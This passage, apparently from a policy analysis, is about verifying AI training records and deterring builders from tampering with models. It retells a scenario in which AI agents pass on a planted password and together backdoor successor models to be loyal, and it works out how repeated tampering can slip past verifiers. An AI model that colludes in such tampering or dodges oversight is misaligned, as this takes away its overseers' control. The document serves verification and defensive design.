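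One fairly easy preparation is to split the process into stages, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* recommends. Several stages, such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model, give the same output every time, so ordinary hashes are enough to check them. Only the training itself then needs more elaborate methods.

Waiting to keep records also affects later models. If the company starts keeping records today but begins from an existing checkpoint, or trains on text that an older model wrote, the new record has a gap at the beginning. To close that gap, the company would have to train at least one model from random weights and have a record for every model that helped. That could mean many models if AI agents already do much of the company's research.

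### Whether the risk of detection would deter a builder

A 63% chance of detection may sound poor for something so important, but it could be enough to stop the company from trying. Shavit and Choi and colleagues both assume a builder who cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Suppose the company gains $G$ if the tampering succeeds and loses $L$ if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability $c$. A company that simply weighs the odds will tamper only if

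$$(1-c)\,G > c\,L$$

With a 63% chance of detection, a loss a little more than half the size of the gain is enough to deter tampering. At 95%, the loss needs to be only about a nineteenth of the gain, and at 1% it would have to be 99 times the gain.

It isn't clear how large the loss would be. Banerjee and Aarne expect diplomatic costs and perhaps sanctions for a state, and criminal prosecution for an insider. But as far as they know, no court has decided whether the main US computer-crime law applies to an employee who subverts a model through authorized access. A chief executive would have a particularly strong claim to such access. Deterrence also fails at large companies. One of their precedents is Volkswagen, which agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations that it had cheated on emissions tests.

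Verifiers can make it harder for a builder to calculate its odds of being caught. Shavit points out that the builder has to commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will use, and that nuclear inspectors don't disclose all their methods either. If the verifier keeps the evidence, a company that escapes detection today could still be caught by a test invented later. Shavit would treat refusing an inspection as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

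All this assumes the company has something to lose. A builder who expects a loyal AI to bring it lasting power might accept almost any risk, because no fine or prison sentence compares with the gain, and a test invented five years later would come too late. Forethought describes how one success could be enough. In its scenario, an insider puts a password into the company's code or a system prompt, the AI agents that read it pass it on to others, and together they tamper with the next model so that its successors are loyal too.

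Such a builder might also keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 63% chance of detection, and the only consequence is having to discard the model. If the company tampers with five models in a row, the chance that at least one escapes detection is about 90%. With a 95% chance of detection per attempt, that chance is still 23%. The company could blame the first mismatch, and perhaps the second, on faulty hardware.

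Against this kind of builder, the verifier would have to finish its checks before the model gets any authority, including inside the company. If tampering were confirmed, the people responsible would have to lose control of the next run. The verifier would also want to replay all of post-training instead of a sample, because a 95% chance of detection still leaves one attempt in twenty undetected.
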